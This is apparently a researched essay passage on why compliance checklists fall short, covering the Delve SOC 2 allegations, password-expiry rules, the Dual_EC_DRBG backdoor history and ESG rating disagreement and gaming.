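The document that software customers most often ask for is a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's security controls. The report is voluntary, but a start-up can find it hard to sell to large companies without one. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) quotes the security adviser Jeff Brown, who points out that a SOC 2 report, which covers chosen controls over a limited period, was never meant to guarantee security.

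Delve, an American start-up founded in 2023, sold software that it promised would get companies through this process in days. In March 2026 an anonymous author accused the company of faking the results (DeepDelver 2026, *Delve*). DeepDelver claimed to work for one of Delve's clients and to have investigated with users at several others, after clients received an e-mail saying that a spreadsheet of confidential audit reports had leaked.

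According to DeepDelver, Delve's platform gave clients pre-filled evidence, including ten standard risks and minutes of board meetings that never took place. A client could publish a web page listing impressive security measures before doing any work. DeepDelver also alleged that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions itself, and that nearly all clients' reports went through two audit firms that approved them without real checks. Development Corporate reports that one of these firms, Accorp, has denied any affiliation with Delve.

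The most specific allegations come from an analysis of the leaked reports. Development Corporate summarises one allegation, that 99.8% of 494 SOC 2 reports contained identical boilerplate, including the same grammatical errors. ComplianceHub.Wiki describes another, that 259 reports all had the same "unable to test" conclusions for the same groups of controls.

The shared wording is fairly weak evidence, because audit reports often start from a template, which is the explanation Delve has given. The shared conclusions would be harder to explain. An auditor can honestly write "unable to test" about a company's response to security incidents if the company had none, as is the case for many small start-ups. But it would be strange for 259 companies to have nothing to test in all the same areas.

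Delve denies the accusations. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* states that the company is an automation platform and does not conduct audits or issue reports. The response also disputes that Delve steered clients to a few auditors, saying that customers can choose their own. Co-founder Karun Kaushik said the posts relied on "fabricated claims, cherry-picked screenshots, and data taken out of context", according to The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper.

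In a later statement, Delve apologised to customers and acknowledged that in growing quickly it "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". It offered free repeat audits, removed some audit firms from its network and stopped any automation that interacted with audits. It also promised to make clear that its templates, including those for board meetings, were only starting points. Delve thereby confirmed that its platform supplied templates for board meetings and that some of its automation interacted with audits. It did not admit fraud, and an innocent company might take the same steps to keep its customers.

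Outsiders have established much less than the amount of commentary might suggest. Y Combinator, the investment programme that had backed Delve, removed the company, and a founder described this as "parting ways". Inc. reports that several clients announced they were moving to competitors. These are signs of lost confidence, which a company can suffer without having done anything wrong. Corporate Compliance Insights stressed that the allegations remained unproven.

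Delve has also come up in discussion of lawsuits over a breach at Mercor, which supplies data for training AI. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reports that the attackers reached Mercor through LiteLLM, a software component. According to ComplianceHub.Wiki, one of the first class actions, filed on 1 April 2026, names only Mercor as a defendant, so it is unlikely to settle whether Delve's reports were sound. A breach wouldn't settle that either, because even an honest audit can miss security problems.

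The AICPA, the accountants' professional body, has a peer review programme for catching careless auditors. Its *Peer Review Summary* (2025) explains that other accountants review each firm in the programme once every three years. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* covers advice to those reviewers on the problems that come with rising volumes of SOC 2 work. If, just after a review, an audit firm started approving reports without reading them, it could issue hundreds before the next review.

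DeepDelver's account is easiest to believe when it describes the failings of the author's own company, because people rarely invent stories that make them look this bad. Delve cut its price from $15,000 to $6,000 once the company mentioned a competitor, and the company signed quickly because it wanted to get the job done. It adopted security policies that staff knew were inaccurate, since nobody had time to rewrite them, and it closed deals with the help of a web page that listed measures it had not taken.

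If the account is right, the client wanted a report more than security. Its customers wanted a report too, and apparently did not check what it was based on. An honest vendor in the same market would face the same demand for speed and have to explain to buyers why its report took months longer.

### What basic lists do achieve

Organisations may still be safer with checklists than without them. Most attackers look for easy targets, and a short list of basic precautions should stop many of them. Britain's government-backed Cyber Essentials scheme works on this principle. It certifies organisations that have a few basic protections, such as firewalls and up-to-date software.

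Careful firms are more likely to get certified, and this alone can lead certified firms to make far fewer insurance claims than others. A lower claim rate is therefore not enough to show that such a scheme improves security.

Suppose the certificate has no effect on security, and that each year 1% of 1,000 careful firms and 5% of 1,000 careless firms make a claim. If 800 careful firms and 200 careless ones get certified, the certified firms make 8 + 10 = 18 claims and the 1,000 uncertified firms make 2 + 40 = 42. The certified firms make 57% fewer claims only because more of them are careful.

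Researchers could reduce this bias by studying firms that got certified only because a large customer insisted, and comparing them with similar firms whose customers did not. Adjusting for size and industry would help less, because it is hard to observe how careful a firm is.

Rahaman and colleagues avoided the problem by running an experiment on a test shop. They used the same shop with every scanner, so only the scanner's requirements could change its security. To satisfy the strictest scanner, they had to remove about three quarters of the detectable flaws. Even to satisfy the most lenient, they had to set a password on the database, hide the shop's file directories and switch off a risky server function. These changes improved security, and a shopkeeper with no technical knowledge might never have made them otherwise.

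The real shops show a similar pattern. None of the 1,203 had a database that accepted the default password or file directories open to visitors, and only 4% had the risky function switched on. All six scanners had required fixes for these three flaws. But 63% of the shops had unchecked scripts, a flaw that five of the six scanners missed. This suggests that scans remove the flaws they reliably check for and leave the rest.

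The pattern has exceptions, since 23% of the shops lacked certain protective settings that all four approved scanners required. The study also had no comparison group of similar websites that take no card payments, and ordinary web software may come with safe settings for directories and passwords by default.

### Going beyond the list

Few organisations seem to rely on a checklist alone. *Above and Beyond* (Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 40 American security professionals, mostly from government, information technology and education. Of these, 37 said their organisations had added measures they believed no standard required. The most common was multi-factor authentication, which requires a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone.

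Of the 40 participants, 10 thought that compliance protected their organisation adequately from most threats, 23 thought it did not, and 7 were unsure. Seven of those 10 had still added something beyond what compliance required. One participant estimated that compliance protects against the easy 80% of threats, and another called it "a starting point not a destination".

Security staff have an interest in saying that their employers need more security, and people who care about the subject were probably more willing to answer. The frameworks may also have required some of the added measures that participants thought were optional. Stevens and colleagues could not always tell, because frameworks such as NIST's do not make clear whether they require multi-factor authentication.

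Still, the survey helps explain why the 148 gaps in the earlier study don't cause constant disaster. Organisations like New York's cyber security office fill many of them on their own initiative. The danger is greatest at organisations that do only what the document requires, and the grid expert had audited some facilities like that.

Participants cited past security incidents more than any other reason for going beyond the checklist, and 21 of the 40 mentioned one. One described a public data breach, possibly caused by a misconfigured database, after which the security team was under immediate pressure to show management that it was acting. Another said that incidents help a security team win a bigger budget, and a third said that perfect security would encourage managers to spend the money elsewhere.

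In security, then, part of the correction comes from failures that nobody can ignore, which a biased hiring model may never produce.

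## Why do listed methods survive after experts reject them?

A breach can push one company to improve its security, but it doesn't remove a bad rule from the list the company follows. Two weak methods stayed in official security guidance for years after researchers explained what was wrong with them. One was the rule that people must change their passwords every few months. The other was Dual_EC_DRBG, a NIST-approved random number generator whose output American intelligence could probably predict.

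### The case for changing passwords, and against it

Security guidance long told companies to make everyone change passwords at regular intervals, a practice called password expiry. *Evolution of Password Expiry in Companies* (Gerlitz, Häring and colleagues, 2023) gives two original reasons for it. A leaked list of passwords would probably be out of date by the time an attacker got it, and an attacker who tried one combination after another would run out of time. Ninety days seemed short enough to defeat guessing and long enough for users to tolerate.

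The second reason is weak even if every new password is random. Suppose an attacker needs 180 days to try every possible password. Without expiry, the attack is certain to succeed within 180 days. If the user changes the password after 90 days, the attacker has a 50% chance of finding each of the two passwords, so the attack still succeeds 75% of the time.

Users rarely pick new passwords at random. Many change the old one slightly or reuse one from another account. NIST says people tend to choose weaker passwords when they know they will soon have to change them, and then make predictable changes such as increasing a number. An attacker who has stolen "Summer24" will try "Summer25". Even a monthly change would come too late for many victims, since one study that Gerlitz and colleagues cite found that attackers used half of stolen logins within twelve hours.

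The evidence on password expiry is mixed. In another survey, users did not seem to choose weaker passwords when they updated them. A forced change also stops an attacker who tries only the exact password from an old leak. Expiry therefore probably adds a little security, but it annoys users and takes up their time.

### Two agencies change their minds

Academics had been discussing whether to drop password expiry since about 2010. NIST removed the requirement from its draft guidance in 2016, and the final 2017 version said that organisations "should not" require periodic changes. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) turned this into a prohibition. Organisations that follow the guidelines "SHALL NOT" require periodic changes, but must force a change if there is evidence that somebody has compromised the password.

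Seven years after NIST reversed its advice on password expiry, Hickford (2024), in *Clarify recommendations about password expiration*, asked NIST to state the new rule in plainer English because many security professionals still believed that it recommended expiry. That claim about security professionals is based on one person's experience.

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) followed NIST in 2020. Its 2019 handbook said users should change passwords "at appropriate intervals". The 2020 edition said organisations should avoid requiring changes only because time has passed. They should instead look for signs of a stolen password, such as logins from two places at once, and require regular changes only if they can't look for such signs.

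No law requires German companies to follow the handbook, but following it is one way to get certified under ISO 27001, the international standard for information security. Certificates last three years, with an audit every year, so Gerlitz and colleagues expected changes to the handbook to reach companies within three years.

### What German companies did

Gerlitz and colleagues surveyed companies in late 2020, early 2022 and January 2023, and compared the answers with a 2019 survey taken just before the BSI's change. The samples ranged from 52 to 80 participants. The share who mentioned password expiry when describing their company's policy fell from 72% in 2019 to 35% in 2023. The most common policy of 2019, which combined a 90-day expiry with at least eight characters of three types, had disappeared from the sample by 2023.

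In 2023 the researchers also asked directly whether the company used expiry, and 45% said yes. This is probably the more accurate figure for that year, because some people forgot to mention expiry when they described their policy. But it isn't comparable with the 72% from 2019, when nobody asked the direct question.

The researchers recruited participants through the BSI's newsletter, whose readers should hear about new advice unusually early. The share of all German companies that still used expiry may therefore have been higher than 45%. It could also have been lower, because companies that care a lot about security may keep every measure they have. Even among these readers, a quarter of those surveyed in 2020 did not know about a change the BSI had published eight months earlier.

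The 36 participants whose companies still used expiry in 2023 gave these reasons:

| Reason for keeping password expiry | Participants |
|---|---|
| It increases security | 17 |
| Official requirements | 5 |
| The chief executive or internal policy | 4 |
| No other safeguard available | 4 |
| Customers require it | 3 |
| It is best practice | 2 |
| The company is already removing it | 1 |

Twelve of the 36 kept expiry because somebody still demanded it. At one company, the chief executive insisted on it against the security department's advice. The participant whose company was removing it said "the auditor still has to be convinced".

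The most common reason for keeping password expiry was a belief that it works, and such a belief can persist even if no list recommends the method. MD5, an old method of scrambling stored passwords, was known to be insecure by 2008. Gerlitz and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which over 20% of freelance developers still used it when asked to build password storage for a website.

The German surveys offer a rough test of whether an official list makes a difference. NIST had also rejected complexity rules, which require a mix of letters, digits and symbols, but the BSI's detailed advice still suggested such mixes. Between 2019 and 2023, expiry became much rarer in the German samples, while complexity rules stayed about as common. If companies had simply been catching up with the research or with NIST, both practices should have declined. The comparison is imperfect, because expiry annoys people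 more and the surveys reached different companies each time. But it suggests that the BSI's advice had been helping to keep expiry in use, and it is some of the better evidence that ossification happens.

### Rules that still mention password changes

Some of the official requirements that participants complained about are still in force. For example, the PCI Security Standards Council (PCI SSC) says in its FAQ that if a password is the only thing protecting an account, the current card industry rule requires the company to either change it at least every 90 days or continuously analyse the account's security and adjust access automatically. The rule does not apply where users need a second proof of identity.

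The requirement is a reasonable compromise on paper. It aims to stop anyone from using a stolen password indefinitely without detection, according to WithPCI's copy of it, *8.3.9 If passwords/passphrases are used as the only authentication factor*. A company can satisfy both PCI DSS and NIST by adding a second proof of identity. But a 90-day limit is probably the cheapest option for a small firm, which may only have to change a setting. PCI SSC's matching rule for the customers of service providers also took effect after 31 March 2025, a few months before NIST published its prohibition.

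The European Union made regular changes of login credentials a legal requirement in 2024. Under its detailed rules for NIS2, a cyber security directive, certain digital businesses must have credentials changed "at predefined intervals", as well as at the start and whenever they suspect a compromise. The rules don't set the length of the intervals, so a company could choose a very long one. According to their text, the rules build on existing standards, which may explain why they include a practice that the BSI had dropped four years earlier.

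The *Technical Implementation Guidance* (2025) from ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, links the rules to existing standards and calls for regular reviews because those standards keep changing. ENISA can update its guidance at any time, but it can't change the rules.

### A random number generator with a hidden key

Encryption depends on keys that nobody can guess, and software creates these keys with a random number generator. Most generators start from one unpredictable number and calculate the rest from it. The generator Dual_EC_DRBG did this with two public constants, P and Q. The constants came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and also helps protect American ones.

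In a simplified version with ordinary numbers, the generator holds a secret number, say 7. It multiplies this by Q to get its output and by P to get its next secret number. If Q is 5 and P is 15, the output is 35 and the next secret number is 105. Whoever chose P and Q knows that P is 3 times Q, so they can multiply the output by 3 to get 105 and then predict everything the generator will produce.

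If P and Q were ordinary numbers, such as 15 and 5, anybody could divide them to find the multiplier, 3. Dual_EC_DRBG used points on an elliptic curve instead, where multiplying is easy but nobody has a practical way to reverse it. So outsiders who see P and Q can't work out the multiplier, but somebody who picked it first and calculated P from it would know it.

The real generator also discards a small part of each output. An attacker has to try every possible value for that part, which is practical only because it is so small.

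### Warnings from 2004 to 2013

NIST's advisory committee investigated what had happened and published its findings in NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology's *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014). Seven outside experts each wrote an assessment for it. Their accounts, together with NIST's records and a post on the cr.yp.to blog, *NIST's cryptographic standardization process* (2014), by the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein, give the following sequence:

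- **October 2004:** NIST staff asked where the constants came from. The reply was that the NSA had said not to talk about it.
- **2005:** Members of X9, the financial industry committee that was developing the generator with NIST and the NSA, learned that the constants could hide a back door.
- **Early 2006:** Two groups of researchers showed that the output was slightly biased, like a weighted die. NIST published the standard that year anyway.
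- **August 2007:** Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson showed at a major conference how whoever generated the constants could have built in a back door.
- **November 2007:** The security writer Bruce Schneier told people not to use the generator. NIST replied that it had no evidence that anybody knew the secret numbers and no plans to withdraw the algorithm.
- **July 2008 to March 2014:** NIST issued 73 validation certificates for products that implemented it.
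- **September 2013:** News reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested that the NSA had put in a back door. Within days, NIST advised everybody to stop using the generator.
- **April 2014:** NIST published a draft of the standard without it, and planned no transition period for existing users.

A product can include several generators and use only one, so the 73 certificates don't show that the generator was widely used. But some versions of a popular encryption library from the company RSA used it by default.

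NIST responded to the early warnings by letting companies generate their own constants. Using their own would have removed the NSA's advantage, but the standard recommended the original constants, supposedly to avoid weak ones. Companies also had to include the originals to get a certificate, which gave them a reason to include the constants that researchers had warned about. NIST told the experts that it knew of no one who had asked to validate different ones.

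### Why NIST discounted the criticism

NIST's John Kelsey, in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*, gave four reasons for the failure. NIST lacked its own experts on elliptic curves, so it relied on the NSA. The small group that edited the standard "ignored or minimized" outside feedback. One member of the group championed the generator and wanted existing products to comply. And NIST's records were so disorganised that it was hard to find out later who had raised which problem and what anyone had done about it.

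NIST staff also told NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology that they had asked whether there was a back door, when they should have asked whether to include an algorithm that could have one. The first question put the burden of proof on critics, who could show that a back door was possible but could not prove that the NSA had kept the secret number. In its 2007 reply to Schneier, NIST treated the lack of evidence as enough reason to keep the generator in the standard.

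NIST responded quickly in 2013, so its procedures probably weren't the main obstacle to acting earlier. The mathematics had been public for six years, and the standard contained three other generators that companies could use instead. The leaks made people think a back door was more likely, and made it embarrassing to keep recommending the suspect generator.

### Sabotage or inertia?

Unlike the password rules, Dual_EC_DRBG probably involved deliberate interference. Leaked documents described an NSA programme to influence commercial standards to help it intercept communications. Two of the outside experts, Edward Felten and Ron Rivest, thought it highly likely or almost certain that the NSA had created a back door. Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer, could not tell whether NIST had been complicit or only negligent. Steve Lipner of Microsoft saw many failures of process but no clear sign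 that either agency had deliberately tried to weaken the generator.

When researchers found the bias, NIST could have fixed it by having the generator discard more of each output. This would also have made the back door impractical, because an attacker would have had to try far more possible values for the discarded part. The NSA, which had supplied the constants, said the fix was unnecessary, and NIST accepted this.

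But the NSA used ordinary arguments to keep the generator in the standard. It said that existing devices needed certificates and that companies had already invested in the design. An honest manufacturer with finished products to sell would have said the same. NIST was already reluctant to disturb existing users, and a saboteur could exploit that, but a practice can also last for years without a saboteur, as password expiry did.

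### What keeps a method on the list

The simplest reason is that removing a method affects products people already use. NIST left Dual_EC_DRBG largely unchanged partly because the Defense Department was already using it. Preneel thinks this was a weak excuse, because two devices can communicate while using different random number generators, so NIST could have allowed other constants without breaking anything. Existing use is a better excuse for keeping methods that both sides must share. Preneel thinks the key in DES, an American encryption standard from the 1970s, was obviously too short by the 1980s, but NIST withdrew its support only in 2004. Each year of delay lets more products depend on the old method, which makes replacing it more expensive.

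Removal is also harder if the replacement is difficult to use. The BSI told companies to detect stolen passwords instead of changing passwords regularly, but gave only vague advice on how. Of the 66 participants who told Gerlitz and colleagues about such checks, 25 said their companies had no technical ones, usually because they lacked resources or the technology was too complicated. Encrypted web connections spread much faster. In 2015, when a free service began to supply the necessary certificates, about 32% of the pages Firefox users visited supported encrypted connections. By 2022, nearly 80% of servers did.

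Lists also borrow from one another, and correcting one does not correct the others. Dual_EC_DRBG appeared in standards from X9, NIST and the International Organization for Standardization. The American tax standard's outdated copy of NIST guidance is another example. A German company could agree with the BSI's new advice and still have to satisfy a customer whose questionnaire came from an older list. Each publisher can also cite the others as a reason to keep a rule, which makes several copies of one old opinion look like a consensus.

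Listed methods often survive because nobody is responsible for removing them. Critics of flawed security standards generally lack a clear way to report problems. Kelsey said that people who found an error in a NIST document outside an official comment period did not know where to send it. Preneel recommended regular reviews and an emergency procedure for withdrawal. Routine updates cannot replace these, because an editor can update a document without reconsidering its contents. For example, NIST revised the standard containing Dual_EC_DRBG in 2012 without removing it. The OECD's two-year removal rule has the same weakness.

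Finally, a manager who drops a listed practice takes a personal risk. If a company ends password expiry and then suffers a breach through a stolen password, the manager has to explain why it abandoned a measure that its customers and auditors expected. If the same breach happens with expiry in place, the manager can say that the company followed the rules. Dropping expiry reduces frustration and forgotten passwords, but these benefits are spread across all the staff and earn the manager little credit. The German survey did not cover fear of blame, so the evidence for this cause is indirect. Fear of blame would help explain why some participants defended expiry because it adds "some security", which is true of almost any precaution.

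### The case for slow lists

A list that changed with every critical paper would also cause problems. Companies plan purchases, train staff and get certified on the assumption that the rules will stay roughly the same. Criticism can turn out to be less serious than it first seems. In 2012 researchers found errors in the security proof for GCM, an encryption method that NIST had approved, and then repaired the proof. If NIST had withdrawn GCM immediately, companies would have replaced it for little reason.

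NIST also corrected itself in both cases. It reversed its password advice without a scandal to force it, three years before the BSI did. After the Dual_EC_DRBG affair, it opened its records to outside experts, who mostly praised its candour. It also promised to answer every public comment in public, and Kelsey planned to keep an address open for comments year-round. He doubted that new procedures would be enough without more independent expertise and a change of culture at NIST.

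German companies also moved fairly quickly, considering that nobody had to follow the BSI's advice. The share that mentioned password expiry halved in a little over three years. That is still slow for a practice that is easy to switch off, but many companies first had to persuade a customer, an auditor or their own chief executive.

These defences don't justify every delay. Caution was reasonable for GCM, where withdrawal would have been expensive and the flaw could be fixed. It was much less reasonable for Dual_EC_DRBG, because the possible harm was severe and the same document contained three alternatives.

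The OECD has even less reason to be slow to revise its catalogue. No company's certificate depends on the entry for SHAP or LIME, and adding a warning would not break anybody's software. Few managers would get into trouble for using a method that the OECD had flagged as risky in some settings. Nobody seems to have the job of acting on criticism of the catalogue, and this is the only cause of the two security cases that clearly applies to it.

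## What do ESG ratings show about selection criteria and gaming?

ESG (environmental, social and governance) ratings come from agencies that, unlike the OECD catalogue, have paying customers and analysts whose job is to decide what to count. If these agencies still have trouble with selection criteria and gaming, hiring more staff probably wouldn't be enough to solve those problems for a catalogue.

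ESG ratings began in the 1980s as a service for a small group of clients, such as faith-based investors. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) reports that by 2020, 3,038 investors with over $100 trillion in combined assets had signed a commitment to use ESG information. Companies therefore had good reason to care about their scores.

### How an agency builds a score

An ESG rating agency first chooses its scope, the topics it will count. It might include or exclude lobbying, for example. For each topic, it then chooses a measurement (the indicator that produces a score) and a weight. In the simplest case, the rating is the sum of weight × score over all the topics.

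Suppose two agencies rate the same retailer. They agree on scope (water use and labour practices) and weight (half each), and both give the retailer 80 out of 100 for water. For labour practices, agency A looks at staff turnover, which is low, and gives 90. Agency B counts labour-related court cases, finds many, and gives 20. The retailer's overall rating is 85 from A and 50 from B.

Neither agency has made a mistake, because staff may stay for the good pay while the company fights every injury claim in court. Changing the weights wouldn't remove the disagreement. If both agencies cut the weight of labour practices to a quarter, their ratings would still differ, at 82.5 and 65.

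### Why six agencies disagreed

Berg and colleagues compared the 2014 ratings of the same 924 companies by six agencies: MSCI, Sustainalytics, S&P Global, Moody's ESG, Refinitiv and KLD, which MSCI now owns. The correlation between two agencies' ratings averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Credit ratings from different agencies have a correlation of about 0.99. A company in Sustainalytics' top tenth could score below average with another agency.

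To find out why, the researchers sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as water and corruption. They estimated how much weight each agency gave each category by finding the weights that best reproduced its ratings. They then split the disagreement between each pair of agencies into three parts. Scope is the part due to categories that only one agency covered, measurement is the part that remained in shared categories when both used the same weights, and weight is the rest.

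On average, measurement contributed 56% of the disagreement, scope 38% and weight 6%. In an alternative calculation, scope mattered as much as measurement, but weight was still minor. MSCI was an exception. Scope contributed 68% of its disagreement with the other agencies, because MSCI also scores how much each topic matters to the particular company and no other agency had an equivalent.

Weights are the easiest thing for agencies to agree on, but agreeing on them would achieve very little. Differences in scope and weight can reflect reasonable differences in values, because one investor may care about animal welfare and another may not. Differences in measurement are harder to defend, because the agencies are supposed to be describing the same thing. Their scores for whether a company's chief executive and chair were different people had a correlation of only 0.59, even though this is a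 matter of public record. Sustainalytics and Moody's tended to reach opposite conclusions on lobbying.

Some of the disagreement reflected a halo effect, in which a company that scored well in one category tended to score well in the same agency's other categories. This effect explained about 15% of the variation in category scores. It may arise because analysts specialise in companies instead of topics, so an analyst who admires a company may score it generously in every category.

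Investors pay for ESG ratings, so a company can't choose a lenient agency the way a retailer can choose its own payment card scanner, but it can choose which score to advertise. All six agencies scored water, and their scores had an average correlation of 0.36. Suppose a company is exactly average at managing water, and the agencies' errors are independent and follow a bell curve. The best of its six scores would typically be about one standard deviation above the mean, which is better than roughly 84% of companies. The company could advertise that score without lying or changing how it manages water.

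### Policies or results?

The weights that Berg and colleagues estimated roughly indicate what the agencies rewarded. Sustainalytics' ratings depended about four times as much on a company's environmental management system (its procedures for setting targets and checking progress) as on its greenhouse gas emissions. Moody's ratings depended more than five times as much on environmental policy as on emissions. The three agencies that tracked environmental fines gave them no weight. KLD gave more weight to results, including toxic spills and waste.

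These are estimates, and one category can hide the effect of a related one. A company that pays a lot of environmental fines probably also has low scores elsewhere, so the agencies may have penalised it indirectly. It can also make sense to score policies, because a new policy is visible immediately but its effects may take years to appear.

Berg and colleagues learned from S&P Global that some rating agencies won't give a company a good score on an indicator if it skipped the matching question, however well it performs. This favours companies that can afford staff to fill in questionnaires. Consistent with this, the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Mitigating Climate Change Through Green Investments* reports that larger companies get higher environmental scores from S&P Global, even after researchers adjust for their emissions. But larger companies may also manage environmental problems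 better in ways that emissions don't capture, so the pattern doesn't prove that questionnaires are the cause.

KLD listed each company's environmental "strengths" and "concerns" separately. In *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?*, Chatterji, Levine and Toffel compared both with companies' later pollution and regulatory violations. Companies with more concerns, which recorded past problems, went on to have slightly more pollution and more regulatory violations. Strengths did not accurately predict either outcome.

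### What MSCI upgraded companies for

*The ESG Mirage* (Simpson, Rathi and Kishan, 2021), a Bloomberg Businessweek investigation, is the best-known criticism of ESG ratings. It analysed 155 upgrades that MSCI, the largest rating agency, gave to S&P 500 companies between January 2020 and June 2021. According to Sustainable Review, MSCI cited an actual cut in emissions as a factor in only one of them. *MSCI Downgrade of ESG Ratings Highlights Need for Regulation* (Ilango, 2023) adds that as many as half of the companies moved up because MSCI changed its method.

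The fact that only one upgrade was for an emissions cut is weaker evidence against ESG ratings than it seems. ESG covers dozens of topics, and many large companies, such as banks and software firms, emit little themselves. Even if the ratings measured harm to the environment, most upgrades would be for something other than emissions.

The upgrades caused by changes in method are a bigger problem for anyone who reads a higher rating as a sign of progress. MSCI has also lowered ratings by changing its method. In 2023 it planned to downgrade 31,000 investment funds at once after raising its requirements for the top two grades.

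According to BloombergQuint's *How to Get an ESG Rating Upgrade*, MSCI's ratings measure the risk the world poses to a company's profits, which MSCI defends as the most financially relevant approach. MSCI's main reply to Bloomberg was that the ratings aren't meant to measure a company's effect on the world. High emissions would therefore lower a company's rating only if the company faced a risk of strict regulation. For "water stress", MSCI asked whether local communities had enough water to supply the company, not whether the company was straining their supply. MSCI also scores each company relative to its industry, so a heavy polluter can get a good rating if its competitors are worse.

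The reply describes the product fairly. An investor worried about losing money has good reason to want a rating of financial risk. But someone who buys a fund labelled "ESG" to help the environment could easily assume that a high rating means low harm. The OECD's disclaimer has the same problem.

MSCI's ratings may also change too little. MIT Sloan's *Study suggests MSCI's ESG ratings favor stability over frequent updates* reports that researchers found evidence that MSCI's review committees often adjusted scores to keep companies from moving between grades, even when the underlying data suggested a change. MSCI objects that the researchers could not fully reproduce its scoring and did not account for a 2020 update to its method. If the researchers are right, this is a mild form of ossification, in which MSCI keeps an old grade despite evidence against it because customers dislike sudden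 changes.

### Selling the factory

Factory sales provide the clearest evidence of companies improving a rating without improving what it seems to track. *Sustainability or Greenwashing?* (Duchin, Gao and Xu, 2025) examines 888 sales of polluting American plants between 2000 and 2020. Large plants in certain industries must report their toxic releases to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) whoever owns them, so the researchers could track each plant's releases after its sale.

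The researchers compared changes in pollution at the plants companies sold and the plants they kept, and found no difference. Sellers might have kept the plants they could clean up, or buyers might have cut pollution at their other plants, so the researchers also added up the pollution from all of the buyers' and sellers' plants. That total did not decrease either.

The sellers' ESG ratings still rose. In an earlier version of the paper, Duchin and colleagues estimated the increase at about 0.5 points on KLD's scale, or 22% of a standard deviation. Their 2025 summary reports a 103% increase, which sounds much larger, apparently because the average score was close to zero. Sellers of clean plants had no such increase, so the improvement wasn't a general effect of selling assets.

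After the plant sales, the sellers' managers were also more likely to talk about environmental improvements in calls with investors. The buyers were less likely than the sellers to have an ESG rating and more likely to be privately owned. Many buyers already did business with the seller or began to afterwards, so the seller could often keep buying what the plant produced.

The sales were legal, and the agencies applied their rules consistently. *The Pollution Shell Game* (Moist, 2025) quotes Xu's explanation that most ratings focus on what a company legally owns and far less on its suppliers.

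The higher ratings were accurate as measures of financial risk. After a sale, the EPA was about 5 percentage points less likely to take action against the seller, compared with an average likelihood of about 7%. A rating of financial risk should improve when a company gets rid of a legal liability. It misleads only investors who think it tracks pollution.

Companies have also moved greenhouse gas emissions to new owners by selling polluting assets. Berg, Ma and Streitz (2024), in *Out of sight, out of mind*, estimate that these sales shifted 369 million tonnes of emissions, measured as carbon dioxide, from Europe to the rest of the world after the 2015 Paris climate agreement. They found no evidence that the companies put more effort into other ways of cutting emissions.

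### Companies that improved after a bad rating

Ratings can also improve behaviour. *How firms respond to being rated* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2010) found that companies with poor environmental ratings from KLD went on to improve their environmental performance more than other companies did. They improved more where improvement was cheap or where they had more to gain from it, as in closely regulated industries.

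A good rating may have the opposite effect. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (2022) reports on some of KLD's first ratings, from the early 1990s, and finds that favourable ones led companies to perform worse afterwards. Chance could explain part of both results, because a company rated in an unusually bad year will probably look better the next year whatever it does, and one rated in an unusually good year will probably look worse.

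Chicago Booth's *One Way to Tame Polluters* describes a study in which Sharkey and Bromley tracked the actual toxic emissions of companies that KLD began to rate between 2001 and 2004, and of companies it did not rate. They found that companies responded to being rated, whatever their grade. But a company's total emissions also drop when it sells a plant, so totals alone can't show whether the air got cleaner.

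### The threat of removal from FTSE4Good

The best evidence on entry criteria comes from FTSE4Good, a family of stock market indexes that admits only companies meeting certain social and environmental standards. In 2002 its operator, FTSE, tightened the environmental criteria and gave existing members until 2005 to comply. *Change for Good* (Mackenzie, Rees and Rodionova, 2011), an early version of a 2013 journal article, examined 1,046 companies that did not meet the new criteria when FTSE announced them. Of these, 388 were members that faced removal, and the other 658 were non-members that FTSE did not contact.

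By 2005, 49% of the threatened members met the criteria, compared with 23% of the outsiders. If members had complied at the outsiders' rate, about 100 fewer companies would have made the change.

The two groups had different mixes of industries to begin with. Nearly half of the outsiders were in high-risk industries such as chemicals, which faced the toughest criteria, compared with 5% of the members. The difference in outcomes between members and outsiders remained after the researchers adjusted for environmental risk, industry, country and some aspects of governance. But they could not adjust for everything, and managers whose companies had already qualified for an ethical index probably cared more about ethical issues.

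The criteria were also less demanding than "stricter environmental criteria" might suggest. A high-risk company needed an environmental policy for the whole group, a management system with targets and internal audits, and a public report. A low-risk company only had to publish a policy statement with at least one commitment, and 105 of the 388 threatened members were low-risk. None of these criteria limited how much a company could pollute. The study is fairly good evidence that FTSE got companies to adopt policies and systems, but it doesn't show that their pollution decreased. Mackenzie and colleagues say researchers still need to find out whether such practices improve environmental results.

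FTSE's approach probably worked because companies knew exactly what they lacked and had time to fix it. FTSE warned members up to two years before it might remove them, sent reminders and discussed the reasons for the criteria. A separate research organisation, EIRIS, assessed the companies using their published information and an annual survey. FTSE also publicly named the companies it removed, which could embarrass them. When it dropped Toyota in 2007 over labour rights, several Japanese newspapers reported it.

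Contact combined with a threat had more effect on companies whose industry and country made them likely members of the index, presumably because their absence would be conspicuous. Mackenzie and colleagues could not fully separate the effect of the threat from that of the discussions, because every threatened company got both. In *Engaging on corporate social responsibility*, a doctoral thesis on the same index, Rodionova concludes that both helped.

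FTSE Russell, FTSE's successor, has carried out threats to remove companies from its FTSE4Good index. In 2021 it announced new climate criteria in *208 FTSE4Good constituents at risk of deletion*. Mayer Brown's *Climate performance* (2023) reports that FTSE Russell later removed 34 companies, most of them from emerging markets and from industries such as mining, oil and gas, and shipping. Many of the other companies at risk presumably did enough to stay, though some may have left the index for other reasons.

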